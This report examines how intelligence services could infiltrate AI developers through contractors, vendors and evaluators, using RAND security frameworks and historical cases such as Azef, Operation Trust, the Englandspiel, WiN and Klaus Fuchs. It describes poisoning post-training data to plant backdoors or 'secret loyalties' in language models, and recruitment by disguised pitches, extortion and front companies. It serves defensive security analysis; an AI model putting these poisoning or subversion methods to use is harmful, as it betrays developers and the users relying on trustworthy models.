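# Infiltration of AI developers through collaborators, contractors and external evaluators

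## Who outside an AI developer has access, and who would exploit it

Companies that build advanced AI models depend on many people they do not employ. Data firms supply workers who write and grade training examples, staffing agencies send engineers, cloud companies run the computers, and research institutes test new models for dangerous abilities. All of them need some access to do their work. An intelligence service that wants to copy a model, learn how the developer built it or tamper with it can therefore go through one of these people or firms instead of the developer's own staff, a form of espionage far older than AI.

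In this report, an *outsider* is a person or firm that the developer does not employ but that has authorised access to its systems, models or knowledge. Because of that access, outsiders are part of the *insider threat*, the risk that someone with authorised access uses it, knowingly or not, to do harm. A *hostile service* is a state intelligence or security service, or a group working for one, that acts against the developer. A *penetration* is lasting access that a hostile service gains through a person or firm the developer trusts.

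A hostile intelligence service can gain access by *recruitment*, winning over someone who already has access through money, belief, pressure or deception. It can also use *placement*, getting its own agent hired or accepted into a position with access. A check before the contract starts may catch a placed agent, but it cannot predict whether a service will win over an honest worker two years later. A service may also impersonate an outsider, or take over a firm that supplies outside workers, who may not know about the takeover.

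### What outsiders can reach

The most obvious target is the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, set out how attackers might steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same approach to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better training method or way of selecting data. A hostile intelligence service may also want to use an unreleased model without copying it, see or change the training data, or learn how the developer's safeguards (its filters and monitors) work and where they fail.

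Contracts differ, so the table below gives a usual pattern that a developer would have to check against its own access records.

| Kind of outsider | Work | Typically within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling and expert contractors | Write, rank and correct training examples | Training data, which they create; answers from unreleased models; instructions that reveal what the developer wants to improve |
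| Agency engineers | Build and maintain software beside the staff | Source code and internal documents, and through them algorithmic insights; sometimes systems that hold weights |
| Cloud and software vendors | Run computers, code storage, chat and security tools | Weights and training data on their machines; code and conversations in their tools |
| Academic partners | Carry out joint research | Algorithmic insights in the field of the project; unreleased models |
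| External evaluators | Test models for dangerous abilities or faults | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards reduced; safeguard designs |
| Auditors | Examine security or compliance | Safeguard designs, access records, lists of known weaknesses |

Vendors are easy to undercount. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name cloud providers that hold research code and data, the makers of collaboration tools such as Slack and GitHub, the makers of security products that read the codebase, and consultants with access to technical systems. RAND adds experts who configure servers, firms that manage cloud spending for clients, and security contractors who handle alerts about data leaving the network, including those a theft would set off.

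Suppliers can be a risk even without any connection to the sensitive system because, as RAND points out, access to a room with a sensitive device in it is enough. Attackers posing as overnight janitors once installed keyloggers, devices that record what people type, on computers at the London office of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank. Some outsiders have deep access because good security requires it. For example, RAND expects a well-defended developer to have an elite external team attack the system with knowledge of its design and code.

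People can also have more access than their formal permissions show. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe AI coding assistants that have access to a company's whole codebase and may reveal parts of it to users who can't open those files themselves. An agency engineer whose own account is restricted effectively has broad access if their assistant does.

A research insight may fit into a few sentences, which makes it easier to leak than the weights of a leading model, which fill terabytes and so take time to copy and leave traces when copied. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief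 trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it, as large states do. An academic partner without access to the weights may therefore still take the more lasting part of the developer's advantage.

### Theft and sabotage

Stealing requires the ability to read or copy something, and sabotage requires the ability to change something. Information security calls these breaches of confidentiality and integrity, respectively. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish two kinds of attack on integrity. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model worse, for instance less capable or more wasteful of computing power. In model subversion, the attacker plants behaviour that serves the attacker, such as a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when it meets a certain phrase. The most serious case they describe is a secret loyalty, where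 the model pursues the attacker's interests across all kinds of situations without a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities this requires but may gain them in the near future. "Sabotage" below covers all of these.

Data contractors rank near the bottom among outsiders who could copy a model's weights but much higher among those who could alter them, because the model learns its weights partly from examples that contractors write. Developers use these examples mainly in post-training, the later stage at which they teach a model how to behave. Most post-training data come from private sources, so an attacker generally needs insider access to poison them. Banerjee and Aarne argue that this access also improves the odds of success, since the attacker can study the developer's filters beforehand. They think developers probably vet this material less strictly than text from the public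 internet, which is a reasonable guess.

An attacker may need very little malicious data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at the AI developer Anthropic needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger, but the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size, and a single worker could produce 250. Inspecting the data afterwards may not catch the poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter them out even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

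RAND's two studies mostly leave out sabotage. The 2024 study excludes the poisoning of training data from its list of attacks, and the other, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, considers poisoning only as a way to make a model leak secrets. Meeting one of the security levels described next is therefore some evidence that a developer can resist theft, but much less evidence that it can resist sabotage.

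### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

A claim that a developer is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind each operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
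| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate; insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
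| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

An OC4 team has more money than an OC3 team, and it also has people trained in human intelligence and physical operations, and the protection of a state. OC4 operations are routine for the top cyber-capable nations, and RAND estimates that each of these nations can carry out more than 100 a year, so a developer that thinks it is too minor to be the target of an OC5 operation cannot assume the same about OC4.

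Each class has a *security level* of the same number, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection meant to stop it. RAND says that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that someone could plausibly claim that a system at SL5 thwarts most OC5 operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the version that covers algorithmic insights ISL. A developer may reasonably aim at different levels for different assets, for example level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so the claim that a company "is at SL4" is incomplete unless it specifies which assets are protected at that level.

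RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs, and explains that the two have little in common except that a robust defence against either costs about the same. It has in mind insiders with plenty of access but few resources, such as a disgruntled engineer or a contractor who copies files to sell them. An insider recruited or placed by a state brings the same access to an operation that also has the staff, budget and patience of OC4 or OC5. Such an insider therefore belongs in the same class as the operation, since RAND defines each class to include the capacities of all those below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address operatives planted by nation-states only at ISL4, and they concede that detecting them remains difficult even at that level.

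A developer at SL3 can therefore truthfully say that it defends against insider threats and still have little protection against a contractor paid by a foreign intelligence service. Protection is weaker at SL2, where the threat model excludes insiders entirely, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

### How RAND's experts judged the routes in

The 2026 study drew on eight 45-minute interviews and a two-day workshop held in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists took part in the workshop, ten in person and ten through written worksheets. The participants judged, yes or no, whether attackers of a given class could feasibly carry out each attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pooled these answers and converted them to a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), then compared the scores with the perceived strength of the defences to find levels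 that were too weak or too strict. Their final list has 44 attack vectors, or distinct attack techniques, in nine categories. They took 38 from the earlier study and added six that are better suited to obtaining knowledge than files. One of these is elicitation, in which the attacker draws a secret out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation.

Participants consistently named human intelligence, which involves influencing people rather than machines, as the highest-priority threat. Only three of them listed it as a field of expertise, so the result does not come from specialists promoting their own subject. The result still warrants caution because the group was small, only one member specialised in supply-chain attacks, and part of the concern was about employees who talk too freely at conferences rather than about agents.

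These are expert judgements, not counts of incidents. Many of the national-security specialists RAND interviewed for its 2024 study said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, so a count of known cases would be too low. Expert opinion avoids that error, but readers cannot check it, and it was least settled where defenders most need it. The study's 32 interviewees disagreed widely about human intelligence and supply-chain attacks, and they agreed far less about the stronger attackers, OC4 and OC5, than about weaker ones. They did largely agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

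For the routes that concern outsiders, RAND arrived at these ratings in 2024.

| Route | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 3 means 40–60% and a 5 means more than 80%. RAND asked its experts to imagine an attack on an average technology company with SL1 defences, and success meant a step that helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker does not obtain them. Attacks on a frontier developer with better protection should succeed less often than the table suggests. But each figure is for a single operation, and a service with a 50% chance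 per attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

### Bribery, pressure, placement and false fronts

*Bribery and cooperation* covers anyone who helps an attacker for money, as a favour or out of conviction. RAND stresses that the recruiter need not say who he is. Most employees would refuse a foreign officer who openly asked for treason, and many would report him, but he can pose as a customer, a researcher or a campaigner and choose a cause that the target already believes in. He may tell someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive that the material will serve transparency, or tell someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast that it will help to slow things down. The target may even take the payment for a legitimate fee. Loyalty to the developer or dislike of the foreign state then offers little protection, because the target does not realise that helping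 the recruiter means betraying the developer or aiding that state.

*Extortion* works through threats, and a capable intelligence service can create the grounds for them. RAND describes a pattern in which the target agrees to a small breach that seems harmless, and the attacker then explains how serious it was and demands more. States can also jail people or threaten their relatives. According to accusations that RAND cites, Russia tried to force Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A developer with contractors around the world may well have some who live, or whose parents live, where the police would help a hostile intelligence service, and the developer will often not know which ones.

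*Candidate placement* costs more and takes longer, so it is rated at up to 20% for OC3 but more than 80% for OC5. Many organisations select people by similar criteria, however, so an intelligence service can, as RAND notes, use agents it prepared long before it chose the target. The same reasoning would apply to staffing agencies, which send one engineer to many clients.

Applying these three routes to outsiders requires some inference. Nearly all the individuals RAND cites as examples of bribery and placement were employed by the organisation they betrayed, including the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, the American intelligence analyst Ana Montes and a software engineer at Motorola. But the routes do not depend on employment, and a contractor with lower pay, weaker ties and a shorter stay would seem no harder to approach.

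The evidence on *vendors with access to information* concerns outsiders directly. Hackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the forms that millions of Americans had filled in for their security clearances. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, also came through suppliers. RAND cites press reports that the attackers compromised five vendors first, and set up several front companies just to get one mechanic into the plant.

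In *front companies and fake collaborations*, the attacker invents the outsider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such operations mainly from OC4 and OC5 attackers. For AI developers, they list invented academic institutions and researchers seeking a partner, joint ventures meant to extract know-how, and firms that offer consulting, supplies, investment or takeover talks. In an example from outside AI, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor in 2004 and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

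A real business can serve the same purpose. An investor might encourage the developer to work with a certain institution or adopt a certain product, and the resulting access would be legitimate on paper. RAND calls this leverage over the organisation, and cites the US Justice Department's accusation that the Chinese company Huawei used ordinary business with American firms to steal trade secrets. Checks on individual workers would not reveal such an arrangement, because the developer's own management grants the access.

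### Why the number of outsiders matters

RAND's ratings describe one operation against one target and take no account of how many people the attacker can choose from. An invented figure shows what difference that makes. Suppose that a hostile service has a 0.1% chance each year of compromising any given outsider, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The probability of at least one compromise among *n* outsiders is then

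1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 200 outsiders this comes to about 18% a year, and with 2,000 to about 86%. The odds are even at roughly 690.

Nobody has measured the 0.1% rate, and the true rate surely differs between a data labeller and an engineer with access to the weights. The result depends on the number of outsiders multiplied by the rate, so 2,000 people at 0.01% also give 18%. A risk too small to notice in any one person can approach certainty in a large workforce. The damage depends on what the compromised person could access.

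The assumption of independence fails when one firm supplies many of the outsiders. In the extreme case, all 2,000 come from a single company, and the only danger is that a hostile service takes over that company, again with a chance of 0.1% a year. Each worker's risk is unchanged, and so is the average number of compromised workers, two a year. The probability of at least one compromise in a year drops from 86% to 0.1%, but if one happens, the service controls all 2,000 positions at once. This one in 1,000 chance of losing everybody is about 20 times the chance of ten or more compromises in the same year among independent workers, which is about one in 20,000.

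Real developers carry both kinds of risk, and 0.1% is probably too low for the supplier. A company that holds 2,000 positions is a far more attractive target than any one of its workers, and RAND's experts put the chance that a single OC4 operation succeeds through a vendor at 40–60%, though against weak defences. The attacker may need to compromise only one person at the company, such as an administrator who manages every worker's laptop and accounts, or a recruiter who could approve one placed agent after another. A headcount of outsiders should therefore also show how many of them depend on the same supplier, and on the same few people inside it.

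## How security services took control of opposition networks

During the twentieth century, security services gained control of several underground political movements through a few key people, then used the movements to deceive the exiles and foreign governments that supported them. These supporters sent money, equipment and people to a partner they could not inspect, and they relied on that partner for most of what they knew about it. A company that relies on a distant agency is in much the same position.

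### Yevno Azef and the Combat Organisation

The Socialist Revolutionary Party opposed the Russian tsar in the early 1900s, partly by assassinating his officials. A secretive wing of the party, the Combat Organisation, carried out the killings. It had about 30 members in 1906. Its leader for several years, Yevno Azef, was a paid agent of the Okhrana, the tsar's secret police.

Azef had offered to inform for the police in 1893, while he was a student in Germany. The party did not exist yet, so by the time he joined it he had been in contact with revolutionaries for years, and his arrival did not look odd. When the police arrested the Combat Organisation's founder, Grigory Gershuni, in 1903, Azef succeeded him.

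Azef's comrades trusted him because he helped to organise attacks that succeeded. In July 1904 a member named Yegor Sazonov killed the interior minister, Vyacheslav von Plehve, with a bomb, and in February 1905 another member killed the tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Sergei. Azef helped to organise both attacks, even though Plehve was the minister responsible for the police. This seemed an absurd thing for a police agent to do, but the Okhrana didn't control Azef. He betrayed some plots and concealed others, which kept both sides satisfied with him.

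In 1905 an anonymous letter from someone with knowledge of the police warned the party that Azef and another member, Nikolai Tatarov, were traitors. The party killed Tatarov but kept Azef. In 1908 Vladimir Burtsev, an editor who specialised in unmasking police agents, openly accused Azef, and the party brought Burtsev before a court of honour. Burtsev prevailed because a witness from outside the party, former police department director Aleksei Lopukhin, confirmed that Azef had worked for the department. Azef fled to Germany in 1909. By then the party had lost members to arrest and execution, and the police had also lost a minister. Azef's deputy, Boris Savinkov, tried to rebuild the Combat Organisation and failed.

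### Operation Trust

Savinkov had worked beside a police agent for years, but he still fell for another deception. After the revolution of 1917, he organised armed resistance to the Bolsheviks from abroad. Soviet security officers invented an underground group that supposedly wanted him as its leader, and they arrested him when he crossed the border to join it in August 1924.

A parallel operation, named Trust, did the same to the monarchists from 1921 to 1927. It began with Alexander Yakushev, a former official in the tsar's Ministry of Communications who then worked in Soviet foreign trade. Soviet security arrested him after he talked too freely to an émigré on a trip abroad, and won him over. He became the head of the Monarchist Union of Central Russia, which the service had invented. Its cover was a business, the Moscow Municipal Credit Association.

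Émigré leaders who met Yakushev saw a former tsarist official with the right manners and opinions, and he really was one. They also believed they could test his organisation. Its couriers repeatedly crossed the Soviet border safely, but only because Soviet security let them through. In the winter of 1925–26 the monarchist politician Vasily Shulgin toured Soviet cities under the organisation's protection to see for himself. His hosts chose what he saw, and he returned unharmed and wrote a book about the journey.

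Savinkov's capture should have alerted anyone dealing with a similar group. A second warning came in September 1925, when Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, crossed from Finland to meet the organisation's leaders and disappeared. Soviet security staged a shooting at the border so that foreigners would think the guards had killed him by chance. The operation continued until April 1927, when Eduard Opperput, one of the supposed conspirators, fled to Finland and told the émigrés that Soviet security controlled the organisation. Whether he was a genuine defector is still disputed. By then, Soviet security had identified the monarchists who came forward, killed Reilly and fed false reports to Western intelligence services. It had also kept many émigrés passive by using the false underground to urge patience.

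### The Englandspiel

During the Second World War, the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation for sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, trained Dutch volunteers and parachuted them into the Netherlands. From 1942 to 1944, German intelligence was waiting for most of them when they landed, in an operation called the Englandspiel, or England game.

The Germans infiltrated SOE's Dutch network through its communications. In late summer 1941 they arrested an agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who was carrying many coded messages. A German cryptographer used the messages to work out the cipher system, and SOE depended on MI6 for its ciphers at the time. TracesOfWar's *England game* dates the real start of the German operation to 31 August 1941 and links it to Hans Zomer, a radio operator whom the British had dropped that July. More arrests followed in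 the spring of 1942. According to Europe Remembers, a Dutch traitor, Anton van der Waals, played an important part in them. On 6 March the Germans caught Huub Lauwers, SOE's first radio operator in the Netherlands, and persuaded him to go on transmitting.

SOE gave each operator *security checks*, deliberate errors to include in his messages. A message without them meant that the sender was an impostor or under duress. Lauwers left out both of his, but London accepted the messages as genuine and sent more agents and weapons to the places he named. He also began messages with CAU and ended them with GHT, which together spell "caught", but nobody reacted. Each new arrival who carried a radio gave the Germans another channel, and from June 1942 they were waiting for almost everyone SOE sent.

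Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch messages contained no coding errors, although frightened and hurried agents made them everywhere else. He sent one operator a message so garbled that no ordinary agent could have decoded it. The operator replied, so he presumably had professional help. In January 1943 Marks reported that all or nearly all of SOE's agents in the Netherlands were in German hands, and his superior told him not to discuss the matter with anyone. Much of this account comes from Marks's 1998 memoir, and he had an interest in showing that he had detected the problem early. But there were other warning signs. Royal Air Force pilots noticed that they always reached the landing areas without opposition and came under fire on the way home. The air force lost 12 aircraft in less than a year and stopped the flights after May 1943. Whenever London asked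 for an agent to return to England, he was reported to have had an accident.

In the autumn of 1943 two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped to Switzerland and reported everything they knew. Hermann Giskes, the officer who ran the operation for German military intelligence, used one of his radios to warn London that the two men had become German agents. The British imprisoned them when they reached Britain and held them until after the Normandy landings. Giskes ended the operation on 1 April 1944 with a mocking message complaining that London was doing business in the Netherlands without his help.

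The Germans captured 54 SOE agents sent from England, and 50 died, most of them at the Mauthausen concentration camp. Memorials give slightly different numbers because they count different people. Englandspiel.eu describes a wall at Mauthausen with the names of 47 agents: 40 Dutch, six British and one French. TracesOfWar's *Memorial SOE agents Quarry Mauthausen* lists the names by date of death, 6 or 7 September 1944, and at least one of the agents, Aart Alblas, worked for MI6.

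M. R. D. Foot, SOE's official historian, attributed the failure to good German police work and to incompetence among the British and Dutch in London, and most historians agree. Some in the Netherlands concluded instead that so large a failure must have been deliberate, and that the British had sacrificed the agents to mislead Germany about an invasion. The damage continued after the operation ended, and British airborne troops who landed in the Netherlands in September 1944 had orders not to cooperate with the Dutch resistance, which by then could have given them the intelligence and communications they lacked.

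### WiN

Freedom and Independence, known by its Polish initials WiN, was the largest underground organisation in Poland after the Second World War. The communist security service destroyed its first four commands one after another, the last at the end of 1947. The service then set up a fifth command itself and ran it until 1952, in an operation codenamed Cezary.

The deception depended on Stefan Sieńko, whom the service had arrested and turned. He had held a senior post in the information department of the fourth command, so the surviving members knew him. He also knew Józef Maciołek, the head of WiN's delegation in the West, who dealt with the CIA and MI6. Dąbrowski, in *Zaplątani w operację „Cezary”*, explains that Sieńko had served under Maciołek in the war and was related to him by marriage, and that Maciołek treated him like a son. Maciołek believed Sieńko when he vouched for the new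 command, and the CIA and MI6 accepted Maciołek's word.

According to the Polish historian Wojciech Frazik, the service used at least several dozen agents in the operation but told only a few of them its purpose. Most people who spoke for the false command were therefore sincere, and questioning them would have revealed nothing. More than one person posed as its commander, "Kos". Frazik identifies an agent named Stanisław Rybicki who played him several times, and *70. rocznica zakończenia operacji „Cezary”* (Frydrych-Dominiak, 2022), an article for Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, names three security officers who used the pseudonym.

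The service also chose the people whom the West trained. In May 1951 Sieńko and Henryk Wendrowski, the security officer who had inspired the operation, met Stefan Skrzyszowski, a former wartime resistance soldier. Sieńko offered to get him out to Germany. Skrzyszowski learned to operate a radio there, and in November 1952 an American military aircraft dropped him back into Poland. He gave Wendrowski the money and instructions he was carrying, and Wendrowski had him arrested.

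In *Kroków siedem do końca [Seven steps till the end]*, a review of Piotr Lipiński's book on the operation, the historian Tomasz Siewierski judges control of communications to be the service's greatest achievement. According to Frydrych-Dominiak, the service used these channels to obtain 17 radio sets, more than a million dollars and several hundred kilograms of gold. It also obtained "Plan Volcano", which the CIA sent to the false command and which set out how WiN should destroy transport hubs and major factories in Poland if a third world war broke out.

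By then the method was already known. *How to Defeat the USSR?*, a study of the work of Richard Wraga, a Polish émigré and expert on Soviet intelligence, describes how the articles he published between 1947 and 1950 got Western services discussing Operation Trust. In July 1952 Radio Free Europe, the American-funded broadcaster, filed a report from London titled *UB Organizing Spurious Anglo-American Intelligence Agency*; the UB was the Polish security police. Nothing connects this report to WiN, but people were evidently discussing the idea that the UB set up false organisations.

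American officials had strong reasons to want WiN to be real. After the Korean War began in June 1950, they feared a Soviet attack on Western Europe and decided to try to build large underground forces behind the Iron Curtain, above all in Poland, to slow the Red Army. *Almost Successful Recipe* (2012), a draft history from the US Defense Department, records that army and air force representatives expected a great deal from such forces. Officials at the State Department and the CIA thought this was largely wishful thinking, but "went along". The CIA's covert operations office also needed partners to work with because it was growing so quickly, with a tenfold increase in staff between 1949 and 1952.

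Polish security ended the operation on 27 December 1952, when newspapers printed confessions by two supposed WiN leaders. Siewierski thinks it did so mainly because it feared the Americans were about to find out. Frydrych-Dominiak writes that Moscow ordered the end because about 100 officers were by then taking part and the operation might have slipped out of control. Both may be true, since involving so many officers made the operation easier to discover. The service arrested about 230 people, and courts sentenced 15 of them to death and 55 to long prison terms. The revelation that émigré parties had worked with the CIA also split the Polish exile movement.

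### Havana's double agents

Cuba later achieved a similar result with individual agents. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and revealed that dozens of the CIA's supposed Cuban agents were working for Havana. The Cuban government then presented some of its double agents on television. Cuba's agents also included foreigners with real careers. Mauro Casagrandi, an Italian businessman in Havana, worked for Cuban intelligence under the name Mario. He also represented companies such as Fiat and Olivetti and became an ambassador of the Order of Malta, so anyone who checked his employment would have found it genuine.

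### Why the sponsors went on trusting

Good results reassured the sponsors in every case, although a hostile service can afford to supply them. The Okhrana's agent delivered a dead minister, and Soviet security delivered safe border crossings. The mistake is easier to see with a little probability. Before a new observation, a sponsor has some odds that a hostile service controls the partner. Afterwards,

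new odds = old odds × P(observation if controlled) / P(observation if honest)

A courier's safe border crossing is little evidence of loyalty, because a courier controlled by the hostile service would also get across. Results are evidence that a partner is competent, but they are evidence of loyalty only when they harm the hostile service more than it would accept, and the sponsor rarely knows how much harm that is.

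A missing security check is far more informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a free operator forgets his checks in 20% of messages, a captured one omits them in 80%, and the sponsor initially puts the odds of capture at 1 to 99. Each omission multiplies those odds by 4, so five in a row raise them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. But if some operators were careless and forgot every time, five omissions would be little more evidence than one. London could have checked for this by comparing the messages with those the same man sent earlier, when nobody doubted him.

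Another reason is that security services used one controlled channel to vouch for the next. Because Maciołek trusted Sieńko, he trusted every courier and commander whom Sieńko introduced. Ten people who confirmed each other's reports gave the CIA no more assurance than Sieńko alone, because all ten had come through him. In the Netherlands, the Germans sent radio reports of mock resistance groups and successful sabotage, and used one of the radios to discredit two escaped agents who could have exposed the deception. A sponsor who wants confirmation needs a source that the partner neither suggested nor knows about, as Burtsev had in Lopukhin.

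The sponsors also explained away warnings, which often went to people whose work depended on the network. SOE's Dutch section existed to run agents in the Netherlands, but if Marks was right, it had none left and had sent dozens of people to their captors. SOE also competed with MI6, which made failure harder to admit. People who complained were punished. Dourlein and Ubbink went to prison for telling the truth, and TracesOfWar recounts that SOE interned three trainees in a camp in Scotland after they criticised their training and equipment.

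According to Frazik, Czesław Krupowies of the Polish security service was one of the few men who knew what Operation Cezary really was. In 1947 a personnel official found that Krupowies had concealed his brother's service in the non-communist resistance and recommended dismissing him. His superiors instead transferred him to headquarters because of his successes in the field.

The hostile service also had its own reasons to keep the network running. Fundacja Pamiętamy's *Obszar Narew* quotes a Polish security officer on a partisan unit his colleagues were hunting in the early 1950s. He wrote that killing two or three fighters did little good because the unit soon replaced them, and placing informers in it then became much harder. The service set up another false WiN command to deal with the unit. Years without arrests or losses are therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

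### What carries over to companies

A company can openly ask for a passport, telephone a former employer or invite a partner to its offices, which clandestine networks could not do. It can also insist on meeting people in person at a place it chooses, which SOE never managed with an agent it had asked to return. These checks would have made a false organisation such as the Monarchist Union or WiN's fifth command much harder to maintain, but not impossible. The Monarchist Union had a business as its cover, and a security service can register a company as easily as anyone else.

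Checks would have been less effective against the people who mattered most. Azef, Yakushev, Lauwers and Sieńko all used their real histories, but they had changed allegiance or lost their freedom. To guard against such people, a company has to rely more on limiting what each person can access and on looking for signs that something has changed since the check.

A company can also be infiltrated through more routes. WiN's sponsors had one main link to Poland, while a large company may have hundreds of suppliers, each of which can bring in others. But having many suppliers also lets a company compare them. Marks could see that the Dutch messages had suspiciously few mistakes only because he also handled messages from other countries. In the same way, a company that buys similar work from several independent firms can notice if one of them never makes mistakes, never sends anyone to visit, or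 recommends all its own subcontractors.

These cases offer several lessons for the sponsor of a network of outsiders. The sponsor should have its own way to contact the people a partner supplies, so that a worker can report a problem without going through the manager who may be causing it. It should decide in advance what to do when an agreed signal is missing. SOE had such a signal but did not act when it was missing. The person who judges a warning should not depend on the partner for budget or reputation, and should be able to suspend the relationship. The sponsor should also tell a partner only what it needs for its work, since Plan Volcano was compromised as soon as the CIA sent it.

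Two Polish cases from 1946 show that heeding a warning can save lives, and that a warning can be wasted if it isn't passed on. Frazik describes how Wendrowski and Krupowies, posing as underground officers, offered to move partisans to safety in western Poland. Security forces then murdered many of those who accepted. Antoni Biegun, who had reportedly heard from Kraków that two agents had got in, refused to go, and most of his men survived. Another commander, Józef Zadzierski, also recognised the trap, but he let Krupowies leave unharmed and relied on a courier to warn others in Silesia. The courier never warned them, and within weeks he was helping to draw more people into the false organisation.

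### The penetrations nobody discovered

These cases are known because somebody exposed them or the hostile service chose to end them. Aspillaga and Opperput were insiders on the other side, Burtsev relied on a former police chief, and Giskes and the Polish security service announced their own success. No routine check by the sponsor ended any of these penetrations. Others may still be secret because no insider revealed them and the hostile service never announced them. Frydrych-Dominiak writes that the details of Operation Cezary remained secret until communism had fallen and Poland had founded its Institute of National Remembrance, although the communist security service taught the operation as a model in its schools during the 1980s.

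The historical record is also biased against failed attempts. When a careful partner turns someone away at the first meeting, historians have little to write about, and Biegun's refusal is known mainly as a detail in the story of those who accepted. A company therefore cannot use the famous cases to estimate how often such operations succeed or how often simple precautions stop them.

The records also require caution because many come from people who deceived others for a living. The Polish security service's file on Krupowies contains both a note that he died in 1949 and reports written by him in 1950 and 1951.

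## How spies entered allied programmes through partners and contractors

Unlike the backers of false undergrounds, allied governments and their contractors can usually inspect the people they deal with, since they work in the same buildings and can ask for each other's files. But organisations often skip their own checks because a partner has already vouched for someone. The best-documented example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb.

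### How Britain cleared Fuchs

Fuchs was a member of the German Communist Party and fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol, relying on information from the German police, told the local chief constable that Fuchs was a communist. British officials did not take the claim seriously. In 1950 Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament that officials had looked into it and found nothing to support it. But *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) reports that the files released by then by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, contain no sign that anyone had examined the claim.

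Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien in 1940, then released him. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians, he was cleared to work on the country's secret atomic project, Tube Alloys, from 1941. MI5 had asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs's politics had ever drawn attention, and he replied that they had not, that Fuchs claimed only a "passive" interest in politics, and that his professor, Rudolf Peierls, vouched for him. Peierls wanted to employ Fuchs. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a personal blog post that cites the archive files, says that ministries gave Fuchs secret work months before MI5 had finished its checks.

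Fuchs then offered his services to Soviet intelligence through a fellow German communist. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates this to late 1941, while The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942. Either way, he began spying only after he knew what the work was for, so a check before he joined the project could have found his communist beliefs but not his spying.

MI5 had several chances to re-examine Fuchs, but as Reynolds shows, it kept asking whether he was politically active in Britain. In 1943, after a two-week check of his mail, MI5 officer Daphne Bosanquet thought it unlikely that he was in touch with anyone of interest. Her colleague A. d'Arcy Hughes objected that such a man would probably cause no trouble but might well pass on information. In 1946 another officer, Michael Serpell, pointed out that Fuchs's quiet behaviour did not reduce the danger. Hughes and Serpell were right,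 but MI5 ignored them. A spy has good reason to keep out of politics, so Fuchs's political inactivity was little evidence that he was loyal.

### Why the Americans did not check him

In December 1943 Fuchs arrived in the United States with the British Mission, a group of scientists who had come to help the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The Quebec Agreement, signed that year, committed the United States, Britain and Canada to work together on atomic energy but did not set out how each country should clear its people. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that the Manhattan Project had accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs "without further inquiry". American officials did not ask what evidence supported the assurance, because Britain was a sovereign nation.

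No other American agency vetted Fuchs either. According to an internal FBI summary of the case, an agreement of April 1943 allowed the bureau to investigate people connected with the project only if military intelligence asked it to. The project sent Fuchs's name to the FBI in March 1944, after the bureau had asked who belonged to the British Mission, but never requested an investigation of him or any other member. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on a general assurance that British security had cleared them all. The FBI had reason to blame others for the failure, but the congressional study describes the division of responsibility in the same way.

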